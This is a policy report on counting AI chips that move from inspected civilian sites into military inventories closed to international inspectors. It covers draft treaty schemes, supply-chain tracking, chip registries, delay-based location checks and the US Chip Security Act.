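# Accounting for AI accelerators moved from inspected into excluded military inventories

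## The chips, the two inventories and the sum that links them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The most capable models need very large numbers of these chips, and only a few firms can make them, so researchers who want international limits on AI have mostly focused on the hardware. Under many of their plans, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and check later that none were missing.

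No agreement of this kind exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals, none of which is in force. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start counting chips at once if governments let them in, but that most of the more technical methods need years of research first.

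Governments are unlikely to let inspectors in everywhere. A state might open its commercial data centres but keep its military and intelligence sites closed, while chips continued to move from the open sites to the closed ones. Inspectors would then have to work out how many chips the closed sites hold from what they saw going in and coming out. Nuclear inspectors have long kept similar accounts, but with chips there is a distinct difficulty in the first step, deciding what to count.

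### From one chip to a rack

In Nvidia's current generation, Rubin, each GPU is a package containing two pieces of silicon, called dies. According to Nvidia, two of these GPUs and one CPU (a general-purpose processor) make up a board called a superchip, and a full rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The boards sit in servers, which are flat trays that slide into the rack. Lenovo builds the previous generation's rack from 18 trays with four GPUs in each. Counting only the racks is quick, but the inspector then has to trust that every tray is full.

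Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap* reported in March 2025 that the company planned to start counting dies instead of packages, so the Rubin rack would be called NVL144. A year later, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) reported that Nvidia had gone back to counting packages and the name had become NVL72. The contents of the rack had not doubled or halved. A treaty limit of 100,000 GPUs that did not define the term would therefore leave room for an honest dispute over a factor of two.

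The larger problem, which definitions alone do not solve, is that one chip can do many times the work of another. The H100-equivalent is a unit that addresses this by rating every chip against one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI uses it in its public estimates of chip stocks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Both figures are for "dense" operations, which means they exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. For the H100, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 1,979 trillion operations per second.

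One Rubin GPU performs 17,500 trillion operations per second by the same measure, or about 8.8 H100-equivalents, so a rack of 72 equals about 637. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists Amazon's Trainium2 at about two thirds of an H100.

The unit is rough. It relies on chip specifications, some of which are in doubt. The published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B would put it anywhere from 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100. The unit also tracks only 8-bit performance, by which a Rubin GPU equals 8.8 H100s. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) puts each Rubin GPU at over 12 times the AI performance of the laboratory's older Hopper chips, which belong to the same generation as the H100.

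The gap also widens with time. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent therefore yielded about three quarters more agent work than a year earlier, so a ceiling set in H100-equivalents would have allowed that much more agent work without anyone breaking it.

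An account of chips needs two columns, one for the number of chips and one for their H100-equivalents. An inspector can check the number against physical chips and serial numbers, while the H100-equivalents give some idea of what the chips can do. An agreement would also need a conversion table settled in advance, so that nobody could dispute a chip's rating after it had moved into the excluded military inventory.

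### Which chips belong to which inventory

The inspected inventory consists of the chips at sites where inspectors may visit and count them, and the excluded inventory consists of those at military or classified sites that inspectors may not enter. Ownership is a poor guide to which inventory a chip belongs in, because one cloud company can run both an open data centre and a secret one. When customers rent computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes the chips to the cloud company that provides them, which suits a study of corporate control but not this account.

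Some sites are hard to assign to either inventory. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the US Army invited developers to lease land at nine of its installations for commercial data centres with their own power plants. The chips in those data centres would be private property on a military base. Whatever the lease said, they would belong to the inspected inventory only if inspectors could enter and count them without the base commander being able to refuse.

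Chips in transit or in storage belong to neither inventory unless the agreement assigns them to the inspected one until someone declares otherwise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take one quarter to go from sale to use. On that estimate, about a fifth of the total sold was somewhere between the vendor and a working data centre.

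### How chips reach a closed site

The simplest route is the sale of new chips to a defence ministry or a weapons laboratory. Los Alamos, which works on US nuclear weapons, expects the first Rubin racks of its Mission supercomputer late in 2026 and the rest of Mission, along with a sister system called Vision, in 2027 and 2028. Chips bought this way may never pass through a civilian data centre, so inspectors posted there might never see them. Purchase records would also miss donated chips, because there is no sale to record. In July 2026 Nvidia gave a DGX GB300 system to the Naval Postgraduate School (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school*). The system is at the Navy's base in Monterey, California (Seck, 2026, *Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base*).

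Chips can also move from the inspected to the excluded inventory after they are installed, as a documented case at Los Alamos shows. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer, built in 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips (each pairs one GPU with one CPU), spent its first year on open research such as materials science and the study of DNA. In 2025 the laboratory moved the machine to a classified network, and by August it was running OpenAI's o3 model there for national security research (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) quotes Mark Chadwick, an associate director, as saying that the secure network had always been the plan.

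Venado is only an analogy, because international inspectors never had a right to count it. It is still useful because the laboratory describes a change of network, which can happen without any racks leaving the room. Rules that defined a transfer as a shipment would miss this. In the more familiar case, where a civilian operator trucks its servers to a military base, inspectors could at least find a gap in a hall they know. The chips most likely to follow Venado's path are those whose owners already intend it, which suggests that an agreement should ask for reports of planned transfers as well as completed ones.

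Commercial classified clouds are probably the largest route by volume. Amazon has announced an investment of up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. Construction is due to start in 2026. GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified work, so only part of the new capacity would be closed to inspectors, and Amazon gives no breakdown by region.

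Power is a weak guide to the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power use of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, and at that rate 1.3 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt Rubin site implies about 354,000 H100-equivalents, and at that rate the same 1.3 gigawatts would power 4.6 million.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, is also working with the defence contractor Leidos. It plans to offer its cloud inside data centres accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the sealed rooms in which US agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. The intended customers are the spy agencies and the Pentagon, according to Constantin (2026) in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. A provider with both classified and unclassified data centres could move chips between them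 within its own supply chain, without a sale or change of owner.

The last route is requisition, in which a government compels a private owner to hand over equipment or the use of it. In a crisis, requisition could turn a large inspected site into an excluded one overnight. Inspectors would know exactly what they had lost because they would have a recent count, but the loss would probably come when other governments were most anxious about that equipment.

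### The basic sum

All of these movements fit into one line of arithmetic:

excluded stock = opening stock + transfers in − returns − destruction + undeclared inflow

The opening stock is what the closed sites hold on the day the accounting begins. Outsiders cannot see it, and public data hardly narrow it down. Trade records give national totals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, but these figures do not show who holds it inside either country. Epoch AI's ownership data place the US national laboratories in a residual category with no full breakdown.

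Subtracting known civilian holdings from total sales does not help much either, because most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. A military stock of a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents would be too small to detect within that margin. So the state has to declare the opening stock, and others have to decide how much to trust the declaration.

The opening stock's weight in the sum should fall quickly, though. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a closed stock grew at that pace and nobody retired any chips, the opening stock would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. Most of the total would then come from movements after the agreement began.

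Transfers in are the declared arrivals. If the chips start from a place inspectors know, inspectors can observe the transfer without going near the closed site. They count the chips before departure, note the serial numbers and record the chips' removal from the inspected inventory. If the chips come straight from a factory, someone has to count them there. Returns go the other way, and inspectors can check them on arrival.

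Destruction covers chips that the state scraps. If this happens inside an excluded military site, outsiders have only the state's word for it. The state has a reason to exaggerate, since each chip it falsely reports as destroyed lowers the recorded stock but not the actual stock. A careful verifier would subtract only chips that were brought out and destroyed in front of witnesses.

The two columns, for chip count and computing power, are also useful when chips are returned or destroyed. If Los Alamos sent back all 2,560 of Venado's GPUs and took in 2,560 Rubin GPUs, the number of chips would not change, but the computing power would rise from roughly 2,560 H100-equivalents to about 22,600. Four Rubin racks, with 288 GPUs in total, would roughly match Venado's current computing power.

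Undeclared inflow is all the chips that arrive without being reported, including smuggled chips, unregistered production and diversions from civilian sites. Outsiders can't measure it directly, but they can limit the estimate by looking for chips missing from inspected halls and for a gap between the number produced and the number declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, and they expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. The total is probably in H100-equivalents, because it is very close to Epoch AI's figure for H100-equivalents sold. Tracing chips to an owner doesn't show where they are, because chips in a cloud company's secret region count as the company's.

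The same paper finds that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. It equates 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is correct for H100s, but a 10-megawatt building full of Rubin chips would hold about 35,000 H100-equivalents, so the computing power that satellites could miss below that size grows with each generation of more efficient hardware. Public maps are far from complete even for data centres that nobody is hiding. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60-odd large data centres Epoch AI had identified by July 2026, some still under construction, account for about 27% of deployed AI computing power.

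### Three things the sum could be for

The most ambitious aim, knowing the exact stock, requires a correct figure for every term, including proof that the undeclared inflow is zero. No amount of outside observation can provide that proof.

Proving that the stock is below a ceiling, the agreed maximum for the excluded inventory, requires less information than establishing its exact size. The verifier can take the highest credible values for the opening stock and the undeclared inflow, subtract only the returns and destruction that someone witnessed, and check whether the result is still below the ceiling. However, the ceiling has to be well above the real stock, or an honest state will fail the test because of the verifier's uncertainty.

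How a state gains from misstating its opening stock also depends on how the parties set the ceiling. Under a fixed ceiling, a state gains by understating its stock, because the undeclared chips don't count toward the limit. If the ceiling is a freeze at the declared opening level, the state gains by overstating its stock, because it can add chips later to make up the difference.

The most modest aim is to detect a large change. The change between two dates equals transfers in, minus returns and destruction, plus any undeclared inflow, so others could follow the growth even if a state kept its opening stock secret. The weak point is the undeclared inflow, because whether others detect it depends on its size. An extra 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 100 megawatts as H100s or 28 as Rubin chips, and either load is above the size at which satellites detect facilities well. Koopmanschap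 and Barten think a facility of that size would be difficult to hide, but they would not rule it out if a state worked hard at concealment. A few thousand chips spread over several bases would very likely go unnoticed.

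## Draft AI agreements and counting chips from the factory

Every chip in a closed military site was made in one of a few factories. Most plans for an international AI agreement would have inspectors start counting chips at the factories and then follow them to their owners. The idea of a directory of chip owners goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on checking limits on the training of large AI models (Chinchilla is one such model). In Shavit's scheme, chips would also save occasional snapshots of the models they were training, and inspectors would compare these with the owner's account of the work. Inspectors would use the directory to choose which chips to check, and it is the only part of the scheme still available to them at a site they may not enter.

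Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production tracking, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

### What the proposals would count

Scher and Thiergart want owners to register their chips and where they are kept with a central regulator, and to update the entry at every sale. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres and check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would keep anyone from removing chips.

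They prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings because they think a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Several such clusters could train one model together over a network. A list of all large data centres would also include classified government networks, many of which have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, data centres used more than 80% of their power for work other than AI.

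*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It covers any group of chips, in one place or on one fast network, with more computing power than 16 H100s. In 2025 that much hardware cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would have exceeded the threshold. By Epoch AI's rating, the two Rubin GPUs on a single board now exceed it.

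States would have 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register listing their locations, models, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Any transfer of chips, even within one country, would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could observe it. Broken chips would be counted as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

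The draft makes an exception for emergency transfers on safety or security grounds, which a state may report as soon as practicable. A government that requisitioned a data centre in a crisis would probably use this exception. The technical body would then verify the transfer only after the chips had gone.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to establish that known AI data centres account for how they use their chips, and that no state keeps hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it could use to break the rules. A closed military site fits neither requirement well, because everyone may know that it exists but nobody outside can account for its use.

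Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking. Three use features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, so they depend on access to the hardware. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering by national agencies. These could still provide some information about a closed site, although Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. Their analysis is limited to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it would not cover a military stock of a few hundred chips.

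*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, takes a similar approach. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it includes factory inspections, production tracking and a registry of chip locations.

### Military sites in the proposals

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no excluded inventory, but it lets the technical body adjust its checks at sites that matter to national security, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. According to the commentary, armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but there must still be some way to verify that their data centres are not doing dangerous AI work. Under another clause, if the available checks cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A defence ministry would therefore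 have to choose between some form of inspection and a shutdown.

A major military power seems unlikely to accept that choice, and the draft's procedures would let the two strongest avoid it. Inspecting a suspect site requires a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own base. The commentary also acknowledges that rivals may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities, and it relies on whistleblowers to fill the gap.

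Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because that could make verification much harder. The US Army's plan to host commercial data centres on its bases goes against this advice.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison does not cover the subject. None of their categories for the proposals' measures concerns military sites, and they leave objections based on sovereignty out of their analysis.

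An agreement with a closed inventory would therefore need rules that these drafts lack, above all a rule for moving chips into it. Such a rule could use measures already in Scher and colleagues' text. Advance notice, serial numbers, observed transfers and certified destruction would all work for a shipment to a military base, as long as the inspectors worked outside the gate.

### From wafer to data centre

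An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a logic die, the part that does the calculating. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic dies. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips in 2025 used versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced printing.

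An inspector at this stage can count wafers but not working chips, because some of the dies on every wafer are faulty. Multiplying the number of wafers by the number of dies on each gives the maximum number of working chips. The inspector would also need Taiwan's consent. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency under which the agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

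The second main ingredient is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die and feed it data quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their records could provide an independent check on the number of chips, because each chip model uses a fixed number of stacks. If a model needs eight stacks and the memory makers have shipped eight million for it, the packaging plant can make at most one million chips. A report of only 900,000 chips from the plant would leave 800,000 stacks to be explained.

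Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the memory stacks on a shared base. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. Packaging is the first stage at which a complete GPU exists, so it is the natural place to start a record for each GPU. A Rubin GPU contains two large dies, so a count that started earlier would have to track which dies were packaged together.

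Testing then separates the working chips from the defective ones. Koopmanschap and Barten include testing in the chain that inspectors should follow, but they name no company that does it. Defective chips need as much attention as working ones. If a plant could write off chips as defective without showing them to anyone, a state could send good chips to a secret buyer as scrap. Counting every defective chip as working until its destruction is certified would prevent this, though it would require some tedious bookkeeping.

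Server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. After that the chips travel in bulk, and a record of which serial numbers went into which rack would save inspectors from opening every tray later.

The last step is delivery and installation. At an open data centre, inspectors can compare what arrives with what the server maker shipped. If the site is closed, their last chance to see the chips is at the handover outside the gate, so the shipping record has to be complete by then.

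Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes left a trace in the supply chain when they bought their chips. They suggest that international inspectors check limited samples of the sales records. Sampling is a reasonable way to test whether a company keeps honest records, but it is poorly suited to measuring a military stock, because one large order could supply most of the stock and a sample could easily miss it. To measure the stock, inspectors would need the total deliveries to closed sites, even if the buyers' names stayed secret.

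### When chips may lawfully leave

How much computing power a treaty has to control depends on how much a dangerous AI system needs, and that amount is falling. Koopmanschap and Barten examine which kinds of enforcement would remain workable as it falls, and conclude that tracking new chips would but finding hidden ones would not.

A search for data centres relies on signs, such as large cooling equipment, that are harder to spot at smaller sites. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has cooling units like those on ordinary commercial buildings. Tracking follows each chip from the factory, so it works equally well for ten chips or a million. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if much simpler chips became dangerous in the future, a state might build a secret factory for them. They expect that such a factory would still be easier to find than the clusters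 it supplied.

The argument assumes that no chip may lawfully leave the controlled group. If that holds, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because no more chips can leave the group afterwards. Any chip found outside it is also evidence of a violation.

A military exclusion removes this assumption. Chips would now leave lawfully, perhaps every month, so a truckload of GPUs on its way to a base would not be evidence of a violation. An operator with chips missing from its halls could say the army had taken them. Chips inside the closed site could also be moved to a secret one without a record that outsiders could check, so the hidden stock could keep growing after the first search. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, cutting the power to a whole facility, would also be unavailable because it requires control of the building.

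Declared transfers would restore part of the verification lost through the military exclusion. Instead of a ban on any chip leaving the inspected inventory, the rule would allow a chip to leave only if its serial number were on a declaration. A missing chip that had not been declared would again be evidence of a violation. This check would work even for small numbers of chips, because inspectors would match each one individually as it left. The records could show how many chips had entered the military inventory, but not which had stayed there and which had moved on to a hidden site.

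### An upper limit from production records

The drafts do not include a formula for the excluded stock, but the records they call for would support one. For a single state:

excluded + hidden = made + imported − inspected − exported − verifiably destroyed

Every term on the right comes from factories, ports, open data centres and witnessed destruction, so no inspector has to enter a closed site. But the left side has two unknowns, the excluded stock and the hidden chips, and production records alone cannot separate them. If the state declares its excluded stock, subtracting the declared figure leaves an estimate of the hidden chips. Understating the excluded stock would gain the state little here, because any chips it left out would be counted as hidden.

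The remainder would also include chips in warehouses and on trucks, unless inspectors counted them there. Roughly 4 million H100-equivalents were between sale and use at the end of 2025, far more than a military stock of a few hundred thousand. Scher and colleagues' draft also lets owners keep clusters below the 16-H100 threshold outside declared facilities, which would add those chips to the remainder.

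Errors are a more general problem, because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers. Imagine a state that has made or imported 10 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors find 9.3 million at open sites, 200,000 have gone abroad, and witnesses have seen 100,000 destroyed. That leaves 400,000, so if the state declares 300,000 in its excluded inventory, 100,000 are missing. But an error of just 1% in the 10 million figure is also 100,000, so the true number of hidden chips could be anywhere from zero to 200,000. Estimates from company revenues could never be accurate enough for this, but a list of individual chips could be, because its errors would come from missing or false entries, which inspectors can investigate one by one.

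That is still far off. The public Epoch AI counts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite cover 20.2 million chips, of which 4.5 million, or 22%, are not traced to a named company. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Even the size of this remainder is uncertain. If the traced figure were off by 10%, the remainder could be as low as 2.9 million or as high as 6.1 million, and Epoch AI's ranges for most individual owners are much wider than 10% either way. The figures are also about a year old. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2026, the world total would now be around 50 million, and the same 22% would be about 11 million.

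This remainder also cannot serve as an upper limit on military stocks. It includes only chips without a known owner, so it omits chips that have a known owner but that no inspector has seen, which the treaty sum includes. A cloud company's chips in a secret government region, for example, already count as traced. Koopmanschap and Barten use the roughly one million chips they expect to stay untraced as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Under a military exclusion that limit would be too low, because a state could assemble a larger closed cluster entirely from chips with well-known owners.

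### Old chips, Chinese chips and military designs

Factory records can cover only chips made after tracking starts. For older chips, Scher and colleagues would rely on a few years of sales records from chipmakers and server makers, together with declarations and inspections. They argue that these chips matter even if new production soon far exceeds the old stock and most AI chips last only a few years, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

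The old stock matters when an account has to enforce a ceiling rather than only track growth, because the uncertainty about old chips stays in the total until they wear out or someone witnesses their destruction. Old chips also become more useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, and some later estimates give a faster decline. At the threefold rate, 100,000 hidden H100s could do after two years what would have taken 900,000 at the start.

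Chips in China are harder to count. Those that Chinese factories make for Huawei and other local designers never pass through TSMC, so Taiwan's records would miss them. Scher and colleagues would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track, but for Chinese plants this would require Beijing to let inspectors in. Imports are also uncertain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. The 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China without naming a company could include both imported and domestic chips, which the published total does not separate.

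The production records for most chips in an American military stock are in Taiwan and South Korea, where Washington cannot easily alter them, but China could build its military stock from chips whose records never left China. The same calculation would therefore give a firmer limit for the United States than for China, and American negotiators would probably object to that imbalance.

Scher and colleagues define an AI chip by what it is for and what it can do, so an accelerator made for an army would count like any other. But the army may keep the design secret. Inspectors could look for such chips through memory makers' records, because today's AI chips use unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and a classified chip that used it would leave a gap in those records. This would not work for a chip that keeps all its memory on the logic die, as those of the American companies Groq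 and Cerebras do. For such designs, inspectors might have to count every large advanced die as an AI chip until the state showed otherwise.

Small numbers of accelerators inside drones or vehicles would mostly fall below the 16-H100 threshold and be of little use for training large models unless someone gathered them.

The larger risk is that a state could exclude a chip plant or a packaging line from inspection by declaring it a military site. Inspectors would then not know how many chips were made, and could not work out any result that depends on that number. An agreement could let a state close its military data centres to inspectors and still give them a usable total, but only if it kept every stage of chip production open to inspection.

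## Chip registries and location checks in United States export control

Once inspectors have counted chips at the factory, someone has to keep a list of them and update it whenever a chip changes hands or moves. The United States is the closest to having such a list. Congress and Nvidia are both working on ways to trace exported chips because smugglers have been getting them into China. An army acquiring chips lawfully is a different problem from smuggling, but both require records of each chip's identity, holder and location.

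### How an entry begins, changes and ends

A chip registry is a database that records each chip's identity, owner and location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that each entry include the buyer's name, the site or country where the chip is in use, and a unique identifier such as a serial number. No treaty has established a registry procedure, but one could be based on the chip supply chain.

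The packaging plant would create each entry, with the model, the identifier, the date and the H100-equivalent rating, and name itself as first holder.

When a chip is sold, the seller and the buyer would each report the transfer, and the registry would change the owner only when the two reports matched. The seller would stay responsible for the chip until then, including while it was in transit. Resales are harder because a third or fourth owner may never have heard of the registry. Moves between a company's own buildings also need a report, and so do repairs, because a GPU that replaces a dead one has a different identity.

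A registry entry should close only when a witness has seen the chip destroyed, not when the chip is transferred into the excluded inventory. The registry would mark a transferred chip as excluded and leave its location blank, but keep the entry open so that inspectors could recognise the chip if it came back.

### Labels, stored numbers and secret keys

The simplest identifier is a serial number printed on the board or server. An inspector can read it without special equipment, even with the power off. It proves only that someone put that number on that object. Anyone can print a copy, so forged labels can hide missing stock.

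A number stored in firmware, the low-level software on a device, is quicker to collect because a program can read thousands of them over a network. But the owner controls the computers that pass the numbers on, and could send last year's list or an invented one.

Mobile phones store a number of this kind. Each phone sends its number when it joins a network, and the network blocks any phone that a central register lists as stolen. IAPS uses this as a familiar example of a device identifying itself from a distance. The comparison does not hold at a closed site, because a phone is of little use if no network accepts it, while a GPU works well on a private network that never checks a register.

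A secret key is much harder to fake. The manufacturer places a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and gives the registry a matching public key. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a new random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, and the verifier tests the signature with the public key. Because each challenge is new, an old answer cannot be reused. A correct answer proves that something holding that key was switched on and reachable at that moment.

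This check can fail if someone extracts the key or copies it at the factory, because any computer could then answer in the chip's place. An owner could also relay the challenge from a box without the chip, in front of the inspector, to the chip in another building. If no answer comes, the verifier learns very little, since the chip may be broken, unplugged or in another country.

Many existing chips may lack a usable key for attestation, or signed self-reporting. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. If so, inspectors would have to identify H100s by labels and stored identification numbers, and H100s may make up a good part of a military's opening stock.

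### What a delay can prove about distance

A key identifies a chip but does not locate it. GPS is a poor solution. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and IAPS notes that anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Most proposals therefore use a landmark server, a computer at a known place, to send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply.

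Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a simple limit:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to this maximum distance. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and both the network equipment and the chip take time to respond.

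A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but not whether it was in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot send it faster than the signal travels, so cheating can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is close to where it should be, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it has left.

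Radio links and hollow-core fibre exceed the limit of 200 km per millisecond. They carry signals at close to 300, which would extend the 1,000 km to 1,500 km. IAPS is more concerned about dark fibre, which is private cable without the congestion and detours of the public internet. Many verifiers would want to shrink the circle by assuming ordinary internet delays. An owner with dark fibre could then appear to be inside the circle while being outside it.

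IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are accurate to within 10 to 1,000 km, and that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variant in which systems sold together regularly check that they are still near one another. A thief would have to take the whole group to avoid detection. An army that moved complete racks would keep the group together, so the check would not detect the move.

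### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares delay checks with the other main options, which are physical inspections, other ways of locating a chip, inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections. It judges each by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

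They found delay checks and physical inspections the most feasible. Delay checks are more cost-effective and scale better as the number of chips grows. They still call the likely cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems less optimistic than IAPS's estimate.

The recommended design is a central system of delay checks, with inspectors following up suspicious results. At first each company would choose its own method. After a trial period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, could require the best one or let companies keep choosing. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it was resold, so tracking would not depend on later owners remembering their obligations. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

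Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen think location checks would help enforcement, mainly by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. They also think the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. According to Voltgrid News, CSET says the checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, and a single landmark would need a reply within a third of a millisecond to confirm that a chip is that close. The checks cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart or show who is using a chip over a network.

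A delay check accurate to twenty miles can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but inspected and excluded inventories may be on the same army base. If the US Army leases land to commercial data centres, the check could not show whether a GPU was in the commercial hall or in a classified one across the road.

The checks also work only on chips that are switched on. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that they reveal little about chips during shipping and warehousing. Avellar would use delay checks first and, if something looked wrong, send inspectors or ask for a video tour, though AI can now fake the video. The same tools might later help monitor an international AI agreement, so export control would be a useful trial for them.

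### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the action log in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. CBO expects the extra work to take ten full-time staff and cost $12 million through 2031.

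Commerce would also have a year to issue a rule requiring companies to report any chip whose mechanism failed to confirm that it had not gone to a forbidden destination. Within two years it would have to study better mechanisms, and it could then take two more years to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the study. If the Act became law this month with the committee's deadlines, the basic checks might not apply until December 2027 and the better ones until about December 2030. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", since an operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

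In June Huizenga filed a version of the Act as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out the permitted mechanisms in more detail:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable
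- delay checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The amendment covers chips designed or marketed for data centres. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or hardware changes, or to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States. The rule on reporting unconfirmed chips, which was mandatory in the committee's version, becomes optional.

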